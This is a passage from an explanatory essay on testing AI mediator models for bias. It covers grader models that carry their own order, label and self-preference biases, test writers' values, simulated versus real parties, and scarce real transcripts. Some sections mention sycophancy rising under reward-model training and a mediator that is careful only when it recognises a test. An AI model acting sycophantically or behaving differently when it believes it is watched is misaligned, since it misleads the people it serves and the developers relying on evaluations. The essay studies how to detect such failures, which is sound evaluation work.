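A mediator model can judge consistently when the parties are swapped and still be biased, for example by counting church membership against whichever parent has it. Rewarding consistency does not discourage this bias. If the model tends to criticise anyone who refuses a good offer, the developer needs disputes in which refusing is sensible and the case file contains the reason.

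### Graders with biases of their own

Another model usually grades the mediator's practice replies, because a developer can't pay people to read millions of them. That model may fail the same tests as the mediator. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared pairs of chatbot answers containing advertising, then saw each pair in the opposite order. Their verdicts were inconsistent 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for even the best model. To address this, the developer can have the grader judge each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that disagree.

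Labels and style can also sway a grader. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that graders changed their rankings and explanations when the same two summaries were given misleading labels. Longer or more confident wording could also sway them, even when the summaries were otherwise identical. The labels had much less effect when the grader had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and could not edit them once scoring began. A grader of mediations could likewise list what the mediator said to each party before deciding whether the mediator was even-handed.

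These remedies don't help if the grader and the mediator share a bias. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4.1 rated the social intelligence of three mediators on a five-point scale. It gave 4.8 to the mediator that ran on GPT-4.1, and 3.9 and 3.8 to the others. The GPT-4.1 mediator may have been the best, but the parties' agreement rose slightly more with one of the others.

Using a grader from another company should help, but it may share the mediator's biases because different companies train on much of the same text. When Africa and Mani used a separate company's reward model to choose the training answers, sycophancy still rose. Human checks are the best safeguard. Automated grading can work well, since the grader's sycophancy ratings in *FIGS* agreed with people's ratings slightly more than people's ratings agreed with each other. But if the human raters also find angry people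 less credible, a grader that matches their ratings will have the same bias.

For simple errors, a developer can have a program with fixed rules decide the case instead of a model. Basu and Chakraborty tested this by having models extract the relevant facts from each case and pass them to such a program. Across nine models, this cut the flip rate by a median of 49%. But GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently. Fixed rules could be used to check Maya's sums, but not to detect whether a summary made her sound hysterical.

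### Test writers' values

Suppose a test writer includes Maya's refusal of 210,000 as an "error" for the model to find, perhaps believing it is as clear as an arithmetic mistake. A model that asked her why she refused would fail the test, and training on the test would teach the model to treat a grievance as a mistake.

The best remedy is to plant errors only in sums, dates and documents, and have people with different politics, religions and backgrounds review every case. If the reviewers disagree about whether someone has made a mistake, the developer should drop the case or use it only to test consistency. This makes the test fairer but narrower, because a model could find every planted error and still misjudge people whose values it doesn't share.

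Balanced disputes have the same problem. A writer who thinks Tom owes Maya nothing for the mortgage might call their dispute balanced at a price of 200,000, while another might think that price is unfair to Maya. No remedy is complete, because someone has to decide what "balanced" means.

### Models that recognise a test

Test disputes tend to follow the same pattern. The parties get matching paragraphs, one of them makes a glaring error, and the model is asked at the end who is wrong. A model could learn to be careful only with disputes that fit this pattern. In a real dispute, the error may come forty messages in, and nobody may ask about it.

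Developers can make the tests look more like real use. With the parties' consent, they could take the transcript of a finished mediation, swap the names and the order of the opening statements, and see what the model says next. They could also compare how many hard questions the model asks each side in tests and in ordinary sessions. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one wouldn't prove that the model behaves the same way in both. No one has a sure remedy, because a model good at recognising tests may recognise the improved ones too.

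### Simulated parties

Simulated parties are cheap and can repeat the same dispute as often as needed, but they may not react as people do. Volunteers rated a sample of Liu and colleagues' conversations 4.2 out of 5 for sounding natural, but that doesn't show that a real person would have made the same concession or gone quiet after a clumsy correction. The choice of simulator can also change the results. In *FIGS*, stronger simulators exposed more cases where the model failed to acknowledge the user.

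The only real remedy is to test with people. Live disputes need a different design, because the same two people can't have the same argument twice without remembering the first. The developer could instead randomly assign who speaks first, or which name appears beside each role, and compare the averages over many pairs. This takes far more participants than a test on transcripts. Paid participants also have little at stake. The sellers in Hale and Gratch's study could earn a bonus of up to $3, while Maya could lose 30,000 and has been resentful for a year.

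Transcripts of real mediations would be better evidence, but they are scarce because most mediation is confidential. Even the court database that Chen and colleagues used leaves out the conversations. A mediation service could ask both parties for permission to keep their transcripts, but people who felt badly treated might be the most likely to refuse.
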